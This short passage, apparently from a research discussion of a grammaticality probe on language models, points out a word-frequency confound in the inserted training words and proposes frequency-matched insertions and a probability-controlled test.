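The training data may also contain a word-frequency cue. The words inserted into the printed examples include "Krenz", "fringe" and "Democratization", while random draws from running text would mostly produce words like "the" and "of". If the insertions favour rare words, the probe could learn that rare words mark a bad sentence. This cue would not help much on benchmarks that compare nearly identical sentences, but it could affect scores on single sentences. Drawing the inserted words in proportion to their frequency would remove most of the cue.

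The clearest test would hold probability fixed. The English pairs already include suitable ones, where the model assigns the ungrammatical sentence equal or higher probability. If the probe still ranks the grammatical sentence higher in most of those pairs, string probability cannot explain that result.
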